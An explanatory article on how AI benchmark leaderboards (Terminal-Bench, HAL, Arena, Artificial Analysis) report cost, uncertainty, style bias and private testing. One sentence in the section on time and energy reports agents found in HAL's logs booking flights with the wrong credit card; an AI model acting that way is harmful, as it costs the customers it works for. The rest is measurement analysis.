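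Terminal-Bench's instructions for running the benchmark already specify version 4.1.0. Under the maintainers' rule, only the grading should have changed since 4.0. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose only from 64.8% to 65.8%, which is consistent with this. An entry called Copilot Fusion leads the 4.1 summary on Snorkel AI's site with 71.2%, but the summary doesn't list scaffolds, so readers can't tell how much of the lead comes from the model.

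### Disclose the setup or standardise it

To address this, evaluators could publish their setup or make everyone use the same one. Terminal-Bench has long standardised time limits. Its *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) recounts how, in September 2025, the maintainers asked the developer of an agent called OB-1 to resubmit its scores with the correct limits. OB-1 came first again, so the extra time had not been the reason for its lead, which readers could not have known from disclosure alone.

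Disclosing the scaffold and memory has the same weakness. If GPT-5.5 got 88.0% in one setup and Mythos 5 got 88.0% in another, readers who know both setups still can't calculate what either model would have scored in the other setup. The correction differs by model. It was 29 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 3 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Evaluators also can't disclose conditions they don't know about, such as how busy a model's servers were during the test.

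A common setup can still favour some models. Few customers are likely to use GPT-5.4 in Terminus 2, so its 54.8% there is weak evidence of what they would get from Codex CLI. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* similarly argues that measuring the best current abilities requires products like Claude Code, even though this makes results harder to reproduce. A common memory limit also favours some ways of working over others. Generous limits like those in version 4.0 no longer penalise wasteful agents, which makes the scores less useful to anyone who plans to run an agent on a small machine.

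The case for standardising is stronger for hardware than for scaffolds. A customer can usually rent a bigger machine, so a generous common hardware limit removes a source of confusion without hiding much that most people care about. But the scaffold is part of what the customer is buying, so requiring everyone to use the same one hides useful information.

Evaluators could get most of the benefits of both approaches by running each model twice, once in a shared scaffold and once in its developer's own. The first score would allow a fairer comparison of models, and the second would show what customers can expect. This would have been affordable on version 2.1, where 16 of the 17 runs on the official leaderboard cost less than $600 each. Fewer evaluators could pay for it on version 4.0, where the most expensive run cost $9,600.

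## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: what a score costs

That $9,600 run was Claude Sonnet 5's, and it solved only 12.4% of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are tied at 58.2% on the same Terminal-Bench leaderboard, so a buyer who saw only the scores would have no reason to prefer either one. But GPT-6.1 Sol's run cost about $600, and GPT-6 Astra's cost about $3,300.

Seven of the eight Waterloo researchers wanted to see costs. A team based mainly at Princeton University built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to report them for agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL's $40,000 evaluation of nine models on nine benchmarks, made up of 21,730 attempts at tasks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. HAL's harness logs every model call, counts the tokens and converts them to dollars.

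Some of the same researchers had argued for this in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). They compared elaborate coding agents with much simpler methods on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. One simple method reran the model whenever its code failed the example tests. It was about as accurate as the elaborate agents and far cheaper, which suggested that some of the agents' success came from calling the model more times rather than from clever design.

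Princeton University's *HAL* site now covers 26,597 attempts. Because the team has paused updates, the newest model among its top entries is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. The site is still useful for showing how much the price of a given score can vary. Four of its nine top-three lists contain a tie:

| Benchmark | Score of both agents | More expensive agent | Cheaper agent |
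|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 68.0% | Claude Opus 4.1, $1,351 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, $506 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 56.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $42 | o4-mini, $11 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 30.4% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $11.74 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, $7.47 |
| SciCode | 9.2% | o3, $111 | o4-mini, $1.74 |

Each price is for a full run of the benchmark. For an agent, the cost per query is the whole cost of one attempt at an item. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 bugs, so the cost per query was about $27 for Opus 4.1 and $10 for Sonnet 4.5. In some rows, the scaffold accounts for part of the difference. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, for example, o3 ran in a scaffold with tools and o4-mini ran in a simpler one.

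### From tokens to dollars

Developers charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). Output tokens are usually several times more expensive, and they include the reasoning a model produces before its answer. A model that reasons at length can therefore be expensive even if its answers are short.

Agents add a complication. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the scaffold normally sends the whole conversation again at every step. To make this cheaper, developers store text that the model has recently read, which is called caching, and charge less when it appears again. The cost of one attempt is then the sum, over all its steps, of

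new input × input price + cached input × cache price + (reasoning + answer) × output price

Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Storing text in the cache for five minutes costs $6.25 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.50.

Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions. At each step it writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,500 tokens of results from its tools, so the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens per step. At Opus 5's prices, an attempt would cost:

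| | 30 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens over all steps | 1.02 million | 3.84 million |
| Output tokens over all steps | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Cost without caching | $5.48 | $19.95 |
| Cost with caching | $1.25 | $3.38 |

Caching cuts the cost of the shorter attempt by more than three quarters. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the cost by 2.7 even with caching, because each later step resends a longer conversation. Agents can take 20 to 100 turns per task, according to the conference talk in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. Two agents with the same prices can therefore easily have very different bills.

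Failed attempts also cost money. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026), a note for investors, multiplies the cost of an attempt by the expected number of attempts until one succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, that number is 1/p. PitchBook warns that this formula understates the cost of using cheap models, because a model that misreads a task will probably misread it again.

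The error can be large. The agent in the SWE-bench example solved half the bugs with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3. The simple formula gives 1/0.6, or 1.67 attempts per bug, but the true average is (1/0.9 + 1/0.3)/2, or 2.22. If the agent had no chance of fixing one of the bugs, the average number of attempts, and therefore the expected cost of retrying until every bug was fixed, would be infinite.

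### Why the price per token misleads

Claude Sonnet 5's list prices are 40% of Opus 5's for every kind of token, including cached text. Sonnet 5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

But Terminal-Bench reports that Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on version 4.0, while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. If both models used the various kinds of token in the same proportions, the ratio of their costs would be

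(21.6/6.5) × 0.4 = 1.33

so the model with the cheaper tokens would cost a third more to run.

The real difference was larger. The leaderboard lists $9,600 for Sonnet 5, 57% more than the $6,100 for Opus 5. (The Opus 5 row has 6.9 billion tokens, so it is apparently a different run from the one in the announcement.) Sonnet 5 averaged $0.44 per million tokens, which is 50% of Opus 5's $0.88 instead of 40%. Sonnet 5 probably used a larger share of the expensive kinds of token.

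The gap is even wider per successful attempt. The scores are consistent with five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, or 330 in all, with Sonnet 5 succeeding on 41 and Opus 5 on 178. If so, each success cost about $234 for Sonnet 5 and $34 for Opus 5.

This is probably not a typical result for Sonnet 5. It ran at maximum effort and sometimes hit its output limit, which Terminal-Bench had not set to the highest available value. The news site Forkast reports that when testers at the company CodeRabbit raised Sonnet 5's effort to the maximum, its cost roughly doubled without a proportional improvement. A buyer who used a lower effort setting might get much better value.

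Forkast also reports that Sonnet 5 splits the same input into up to 35% more tokens than earlier models do. Two models with the same price per million tokens can therefore cost different amounts to process the same text.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied at 67.42% on Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, using the same scaffold. Flash has lower prices per million input and output tokens ($1.50 and $9, against $2 and $12 for Pro), but it cost $1.19 per test and Pro cost $0.52.

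Some sites try to deal with the problem by blending the prices into one. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* assumes seven cached tokens and two new input tokens for every output token. By that formula, a million tokens cost $3.85 on Opus 5 and $1.54 on Sonnet 5, about four times each model's average on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The blend assumes far too little caching for this kind of work. At Anthropic's list prices, the bills would have been higher unless cached text made up at least 86% of Sonnet 5's tokens and 91% of Opus 5's.

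### Drawing a Pareto frontier

A buyer who cares about both accuracy and cost can start by discarding every model that another model beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. The models that remain form the Pareto frontier.

To find it, sort the models from cheapest to most expensive and go down the list, keeping a model only if its score is higher than every score before it. These are some of the results on Terminal-Bench 4.0:

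| Model | Cost of the run | Score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $100 | 16.4% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $300 | 17.3% | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $600 | 58.2% | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | $1,500 | 49.4% | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | $3,300 | 58.2% | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4,700 | 64.8% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $7,300 | 61.8% | No |

Of the 22 models with a listed cost, only the four marked "Yes" are on the frontier. Sonnet 5.5 is second by score, but Opus 5.5 scores higher and costs less. For most buyers, the choice is whether 6.6 more points are worth almost eight times the price.

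A model can be on the frontier and still perform poorly. The cheapest model is always on it unless another costs the same and scores higher, and the cheapest here, GPT-6 Luna, fails five tasks out of six. The frontier also doesn't account for uncertainty. GPT-5.6 Luna is on it because it succeeded in three more attempts out of 330 than GPT-6 Luna, a difference that could easily be luck.

HAL draws its frontier more strictly, by joining the best models with straight lines and dropping any model below a line, because a user can split tasks between two models. Someone who sent 60% of tasks to GPT-6 Luna and 40% to GPT-6.1 Sol would pay $300 and solve about 33% of all tasks on average. GPT-5.6 Luna solves 17% for the same money, so HAL would leave it off the frontier. HAL also includes a point at zero cost and zero accuracy, since anyone can choose not to use an agent.

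By this method, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier of a HAL benchmark, on average. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, for seven benchmarks, partly because its tokens cost less than a hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1's. GPT-5 was on the frontier for four benchmarks and DeepSeek R1 for none.

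Changing the scaffold can greatly change a model's position on such a chart. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, GPT-5 scored 42.3% for $171 with the SeeAct scaffold, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% for $1,577 with Browser-Use. These costs reflect both the model and the scaffold. The Claude models did better with Browser-Use, and OpenAI's did better with SeeAct.

### Three more solutions on ScienceAgentBench

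The frontier shows the available trade-offs between score and cost, but not whether any of them is worth making. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis and visualisation. GPT-5 scored 30%, and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

Let one attempt by o4-mini cost 1 unit and one by GPT-5 cost 5. Over 100 items:

| | Total cost | Solved | Cost per solved item |
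|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 27 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 500 | 30 | 16.7 |

GPT-5 costs 4.5 times as much as o4-mini per solved item. Its three extra solutions cost as much as 400 o4-mini attempts, or about 133 attempts each, so GPT-5 is worth the money only if a solution is worth more than that. If an o4-mini attempt cost 5 cents, each extra solution would cost $6.67, which may be little compared with a scientist's salary.

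Someone also has to check which answers are right, and the cost of checking can reverse the comparison. Suppose checking an answer costs r units whichever model wrote it. The cost per solved item is then 100(1 + r)/27 for o4-mini and 100(5 + r)/30 for GPT-5, and the two are equal when r is 35. At 5 cents a unit, that is $1.75 per answer. Above that, GPT-5 costs less per solved item because the user spends less on checking wrong answers.

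All of this assumes that the 3-point gap is accurate, which is risky with a benchmark of only 102 items. If the two models' answers were as strongly correlated as those of models A and B in the Open LLM Leaderboard example, the standard error of the gap would be about 4 points, and the 95% interval would run from roughly −5 to 11 points. GPT-5's extra solutions would cost about 38 units each at the top of that range. At the bottom, o4-mini would be the better model even though GPT-5 costs 400 units more.

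The cost per solved item is much less sensitive to the uncertainty. If o4-mini's score is held at 27%, o4-mini stays between about 3.6 and 6 times cheaper per solved item over the whole interval. So a leaderboard could reasonably print the cost per solved item to one decimal place, but the price of an extra solution needs a range, which may have no upper limit.

A buyer looking at the full leaderboard would probably have chosen neither model. In a September 2025 post on Princeton University's *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter*, Kapoor reported that o3 led the benchmark at a lower cost than GPT-5. HAL lists o3 at 33.3% for $11.69. GPT-5 was therefore off the frontier, and the buyer's choice was between o3 and something cheaper.

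### Paying for more reasoning

Raising a model's reasoning effort means paying for more output tokens. HAL's abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", and in those runs the extra tokens would be a waste of money.

The evidence comes from four models, each run at two reasoning settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 ran with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high, while o4-mini ran at low and high. This gave 36 comparisons between settings with the same model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, accuracy at the higher setting was equal or lower.

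"Equal or lower" is a weaker result than the abstract suggests, because some of the 21 were ties. Even without ties, if effort made no difference, each comparison would be a coin toss, and 21 or more of the 36 would come out lower about one time in five. The result is therefore consistent with extra reasoning having no effect on average, and it doesn't show that reasoning does harm. The count also doesn't measure how large the gains and losses were.

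The "high" setting for the Claude models allowed 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which is very little by current standards. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 45 points more at maximum effort than at low effort. The HAL result is best read as a reason to test several effort levels on the actual task, since a higher setting costs more even when it scores the same.

### How ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis report cost

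ARC Prize plots score against cost per task, with a line joining each model's results at different reasoning levels. The line typically flattens with longer reasoning, so readers can see where extra spending stops helping. A table that lists only each model's best setting doesn't show this.

The chart is also useful because the ARC-AGI-3 score accounts for actions but not money. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, but a model can do a lot of expensive reasoning between actions.

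In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced measures of the average cost, time and output tokens per task in its Intelligence Index. At the time, GPT-5.5 scored 55 at $0.99 per task, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 at $1.78. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, scored 44 at $0.04.

The June version divided the total cost by the number of tasks. The firm's current definition weights each benchmark by its share of the index, so older and newer figures may not be comparable. The firm uses either the developer's price or the median price across companies that sell access to the model.

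Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the firm takes token counts from the test but measures typical caching separately, on live services. The firm's cost figure therefore estimates what an ordinary customer would pay. This is sensible, because a test may get unusually good or bad caching depending on how the evaluator schedules it. But the estimate can differ from what the evaluator was billed, and it will probably differ somewhat from the costs that ARC Prize and HAL report.

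The average cost across the index can also be far from the cost of any particular job, so the firm publishes costs for individual benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* divides the cost per task into new input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and answers. A buyer can use this breakdown to see whether a model is expensive because it reasons too much or because its conversations are long.

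### Changing prices and missing prices

Any cost on a leaderboard goes out of date. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, and according to the talk on Conffab, the cost of a given level of ability falls by an estimated factor of 10 to 100 within six to eighteen months. HAL used prices from September 24, 2025, so its costs would be a poor guide to a 2027 budget, but they are still a fair record of how the models compared on that date.

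Customers may not pay the list price. A million input tokens for Opus 5 cost $5 at the standard rate, $2.50 for customers who let Anthropic process requests in batches, and $6 on Amazon's cloud for the US government. Anthropic also excludes promotional prices from its list. A developer may sell access at a loss to win customers. Somebody choosing a model this month can take advantage of the low price, but a company that builds a product around it runs the risk that the price could rise later.

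Open models that people run on their own computers have no list price. The Artificial Analysis page on Terminal-Bench 4.0 lists K2 Horizon, a model with 375 billion parameters, at $0.00 per task. Running a model that size costs money, so the zero presumably means that no company was selling access at a listed price. A blank would be better, because a cost of zero makes the model look like the best value on a chart.

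Evaluators can instead report how long the computers ran, as the Stockholm researchers did on SWE-bench Verified, and users can convert the hours into a cost using their own GPU prices. A company whose GPUs sit idle half the time pays twice as much for each hour of work as one whose GPUs are always busy.

The usual reply to these objections is that leaderboards should publish token counts so that users can work out the cost at their own prices. This mostly works, but the counts need to be broken down by type of token. At list price, Sonnet 5's 21.6 billion tokens would cost $4,320 if they were all cached and $216,000 if they were all output. Prices for different types of token also change separately. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the price of reading cached text from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens but kept ordinary input and output prices the same. A user would need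 to know how many tokens were cached to estimate the savings from a similar cut.

A user who has the count for each kind of token can recalculate the cost in a few minutes when a discount applies or a price changes. HAL also publishes its full logs, encrypted so that the answers don't leak into training data. The main remaining unknown is how much caching a user would get, which depends on the company that runs the model and on how quickly one request follows another.

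Token counts are a poor substitute for prices, though. Claude Opus 4.1 was on HAL's frontier of accuracy and tokens for three of eight benchmarks, but on its frontier of accuracy and dollars for only one. Terminal-Bench drew both kinds of frontier for its science benchmark, and only Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 were on both. A leaderboard that reported tokens instead of dollars would make models with expensive tokens look more cost-efficient than they are.

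### Time, energy and expensive mistakes

Dollar and token counts don't show how long a user has to wait. In the Vals AI results, GPT-5.5 took 38 minutes per test, while Claude Opus 4.8 took 8 minutes and scored 3 points lower. Gemini 3.5 Flash cost more than twice as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro for the same score, but it finished in 7 minutes instead of 9, and some buyers might pay extra for the time saved.

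HAL leaves out waiting time because it runs hundreds of attempts at once, and the resulting congestion would make the times unrepresentative. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by estimating time as output tokens divided by the model's normal output speed. In June its estimates ranged from 1.5 minutes per task for Grok 4.3 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These estimates exclude the time an agent spends waiting for its own commands to finish, which could be most of the total for a task such as compiling a large program.

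Energy use is harder to report. The energy used per token depends on the model's size, the hardware and how many requests it handles at once, and developers of closed models seldom disclose these. Price is a weak guide to energy use because it also reflects profit, research costs and discounts. For closed models, an outsider probably can't report more than the question marks in Amsterdam's overview.

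The cost of an attempt also excludes any damage the agent does. Benchmarks for web agents give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details. When Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search HAL's logs, they found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. One such mistake could easily cost a customer more than all the tokens in the run.

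## Arena: what published intervals on human votes leave out

Arena ranks models by people's votes, whereas HAL's benchmarks need answer keys or tests. All eight Waterloo researchers preferred ranking by votes. The research group LMSYS started Arena in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, which was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. On November 22, 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon.

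Arena publishes a margin of error for every score and a range of possible ranks for every model. These account for chance variation from the limited number of votes, but not for who votes, what people ask for, how much voters like long answers or which models developers choose to enter.

### From votes to scores

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would be unfair, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look too good. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every model a score and predicts each vote from the gap between two scores:

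P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(S_A − S_B)/400))

S_A and S_B are the two scores. If A leads by 10 points, the exponent is −0.025, and 10 to that power is 0.944. The probability is 1/1.944, so A should win about 51.4% of its votes against B, counting a tie as half a win. Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead corresponds to a 51.0% win rate, and a 100-point lead to 64%.

A computer finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. We can use these scores to compare two models even if nobody has voted on that pair. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, then A is 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time. But real preferences may not be this consistent, because C might do unusually well against A in particular, and a single score per model can't represent that.

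Arena originally used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game. It switched to the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023 because, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), that model gave much more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals.

Small leads take a lot of votes to confirm. For an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point lead, using only direct votes between the two models, Arena would need about

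(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/0.0144² = 9,500 votes

where 0.25 is the variance of a nearly even vote and 0.0144 is the lead over 50%.

### From scores to ranks

These rows come from another of Arena's tables, as it stood in mid-November 2026:

| Place | Developer | Score | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1564 ± 25 | 605 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Google | 1545 ± 12 | 2,927 | 1 to 3 |
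| 3 | Meta | 1525 ± 15 | 1,843 | 1 to 11 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1517 ± 8 | 7,395 | 3 to 12 |
| 50 | Google | 1476 ± 22 | 709 | 9 to 102 |

Arena introduced these rank intervals, which it calls rank spreads, in November 2025. A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval has an upper end above the lower end of its own.

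The Meta model's interval runs from 1510 to 1540. No other model's interval starts above 1540, so the model could be first. Ten other models have intervals that reach above 1510, so it could also be eleventh. The Google model in 50th place could be anywhere from 9th to 102nd, mainly because it has only 709 votes.

This rule is more cautious than a direct comparison of two models. If both scores have a margin of 7 points, the rule separates them only when they are more than 14 points apart, while a direct comparison would need a gap of about 10. The extra caution is reasonable on a leaderboard with hundreds of models.

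Arena defines ties too broadly, though, when it says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. The rank spreads of the models in second and fourth place both include third, so by this definition the models are tied. But their intervals, 1533 to 1557 and 1509 to 1525, don't overlap.

### Two votes out of 57,477

A few unusual votes can change the order of models that are nearly tied. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores. The recalculation confirmed every change they report, but they may have missed others.

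| Source of results | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert voters) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. A vote's influence on a score is the difference between the result and the predicted probability, so upsets like these have the most influence. The difference is 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent and 0.91 for a loss to an opponent 400 points lower.

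The result is less alarming than it sounds because Huang and colleagues deliberately picked the most damaging votes. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the ranking. The two models were also successive versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores. Basketball rankings were fragile too.

More worryingly, rankings based on confidence intervals were also sensitive to removing a small share of votes. In some arenas, the intervals left one model alone in first place, but it lost its sole lead when those votes were removed. A confidence interval doesn't show how a score would change if one kind of vote were removed, such as votes from people who prefer short answers.

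Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench held up better because it used expert voters and 80 carefully written questions. It also compared only six models, so the top two may have been further apart. They recommend that arenas ask voters how confident they are and filter out requests that reveal little about the models.

### Long answers and bullet points

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted, even if its content is no better. In August 2024, the group behind Arena added a correction for this, called style control, which it explains in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* The method treats style almost like another competitor with its own score. In the Bradley-Terry calculation, the probability of a win then depends on

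(strength of A − strength of B) + Σ (style coefficient × style difference)

The style differences cover length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. The length difference is (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B), which is then normalised. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. If normalising means measuring in standard deviations, a model whose answer was one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival's would win about 56% of votes. That is equivalent to about 43 points on Arena's scale, more than four times the 10-point lead in the example.

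The correction moved several models a long way:

| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Style control can also overcorrect. A model that explains its reasoning may write answers that are both longer and better, and the calculation could attribute part of that advantage to length. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effect of style properly.

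Arena still uses style control. A dataset it released in April 2026 includes the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. Comparing the two versions is informative because a model that drops sharply under style control is probably popular partly because of its presentation.

Arena has since used the same technique on two other biases, described in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of ordinary chats into votes between two random models. In these chats, voters tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena corrected both biases, but its margins of error can't reveal a bias that nobody has noticed yet.

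### What people ask for

The new votes also shifted the mix of requests toward longer and harder ones and more coding. More votes narrow the intervals, but the new mix slightly changes what the score measures.

The leader depends on the type of request. On November 22, Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth overall but first in Arena's creative writing category, with 1,525 points to Gemini 4 Carbon's 1,518. Carbon led the software and IT category by only one point.

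These categories give some idea of how much the mix of votes matters. Creative writing accounts for about 16% of all votes. Fable 5.2 leads Carbon by 7 points there but trails by 25 overall, so it must trail by roughly 31 on everything else. By this rough calculation, Fable 5.2 would overtake Carbon only if creative writing made up more than about 80% of votes. Carbon's overall lead is therefore fairly safe, but the creative writing scores are still more relevant to someone who wants help with a novel.

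A language model sorts the requests into categories, which adds another source of error. In its July 2025 data release, Arena (2025) reported that the mix of categories had shifted largely because it had switched sorting models. The new model put fewer requests into the instruction-following category.

### Private tests before release

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. They can use the results to choose which version to release, and the public never sees the other versions' scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied records of 2 million votes and argued that this practice, along with unequal access to data, had distorted the rankings.

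"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private models from Meta before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. When a developer tests many versions and publishes the best score, the winner's curse inflates that score, as it does top scores on static benchmarks.

To test this, the team entered two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

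Arena replied that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because choosing the best of several scores exploits such noise.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and, elsewhere, about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions, and that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points.

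Arena's margins of error allow a rough check. A model with about 3,000 votes has a margin of 11 points, which implies a standard error of 5.6. The highest score among 50 identical models would on average be 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 13 points, which is close to Arena's figure. With 1,000 votes each, the minimum Arena requires, the highest score among 27 identical models would on average be about 18 points too high. On November 22, an extra 18 points would have moved the fifth-place model up to second.

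Arena says this advantage fades as new votes arrive after release. If 3,000 early votes were 13 points too favourable and 3,000 new ones were unbiased, the combined score would still be about 6 points too high. After 27,000 new votes, the error would be about 1 point.

Real versions also differ in quality, so some of the gain from testing many is genuine, as Arena argues. But the improvement is in winning Arena's votes, which may not help users elsewhere. Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry, for example, was a version that Meta had customised, in Arena's words, "to optimize for human preference". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the version Meta had released publicly.

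### Who gets the data

Developers can also learn from the requests their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena showed some developers' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of votes, compared with 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka.

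Arena objected that open models had received 40.9% of the votes, not 8.8%. The 8.8% figure, from Singh and colleagues, covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

To estimate how useful Arena data is, the team trained a model on different mixtures. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training set. Arena replied that this benchmark uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't apply to human votes. The result is stronger evidence that the data helps on Arena-style requests than that it would double a model's win rate on Arena itself.

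Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes Aya and competes on Arena. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers, according to its *FAQ*.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, adopts one of them fully:

| Recommendation | Current policy |
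|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private version | Arena shares scores only with the developer |
| Limit the number of private versions | No limit except Arena's capacity |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models mainly where scores are most uncertain | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Since September 2025, Arena has labelled a model's score "preliminary" if the votes came from private testing, and it keeps the label until enough new votes arrive after release. Readers can now see that an early score may be partly due to luck, but they still can't tell whether the developer tested two versions or 27.

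Arena denies that private testing was a secret policy. LMSYS (2024) had published rules for it in March 2024, including an offer to share up to 20% of the votes with the developer. But in its reply, Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests the earlier rules were unclear on the main point.

In its first response to the criticism, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison objected that this missed the point, because the unpublished scores would help people judge how good a company is at building models. As a compromise, Arena could publish how many versions a developer tested and the range of their scores, without describing the versions.

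### Costs and categories for agents

In June 2026, Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agents, Agent Arena, which uses records of real work instead of votes between two answers. Arena assigns a model to each session at random, then measures outcomes such as whether the user marked the task a success, praised or complained about the result, or had to correct the agent. The main score, net improvement, is based on how much better these outcomes are with a given model than with the average model. Random assignment makes the comparison fairer because no model gets only the easy jobs.

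The score still depends on how Arena defines each measure. Until September 2026, the measure for handling corrections gave no credit to a model that got everything right the first time. In October, Arena redefined its measure of command-line errors, and many models moved on the leaderboard. Margins of error for the old measures would not have shown either problem.

In August 2026, Arena added the cost per task. It calculates this in three steps:

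1. Divide each session into tasks. Someone might ask an agent to rearrange a piece of sheet music for violin and request changes over four turns. All four turns count as one task.
2. Calculate what the model's work on each task cost.
3. Use at most the first three tasks in each session.

The third step is necessary because tasks cost more as the conversation grows. Suppose the tasks in a session cost 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 cents. A user who stops after three pays an average of 20 cents per task, while a user who completes all six pays 35. The limit counts both sessions as 20 cents per task, so a model doesn't look more expensive because people liked it enough to keep using it.

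The limit doesn't remove the problem completely, because a model whose users leave after one task would average only 10 cents. It also makes the figure too low for people who work in long sessions. In June, Arena reported that 8% of recent sessions ended with at least a million input tokens in the final turn.

Arena plots net improvement against cost per task and marks the Pareto frontier. Readers can switch between cheap, median and expensive tasks (the 25th, 50th and 95th percentiles of cost). This is useful because a model may be cheap for a single illustration but expensive for an app that takes hours to build. Arena found that some models with lower list prices cost more in practice, because they took more steps or needed more turns to satisfy the user.

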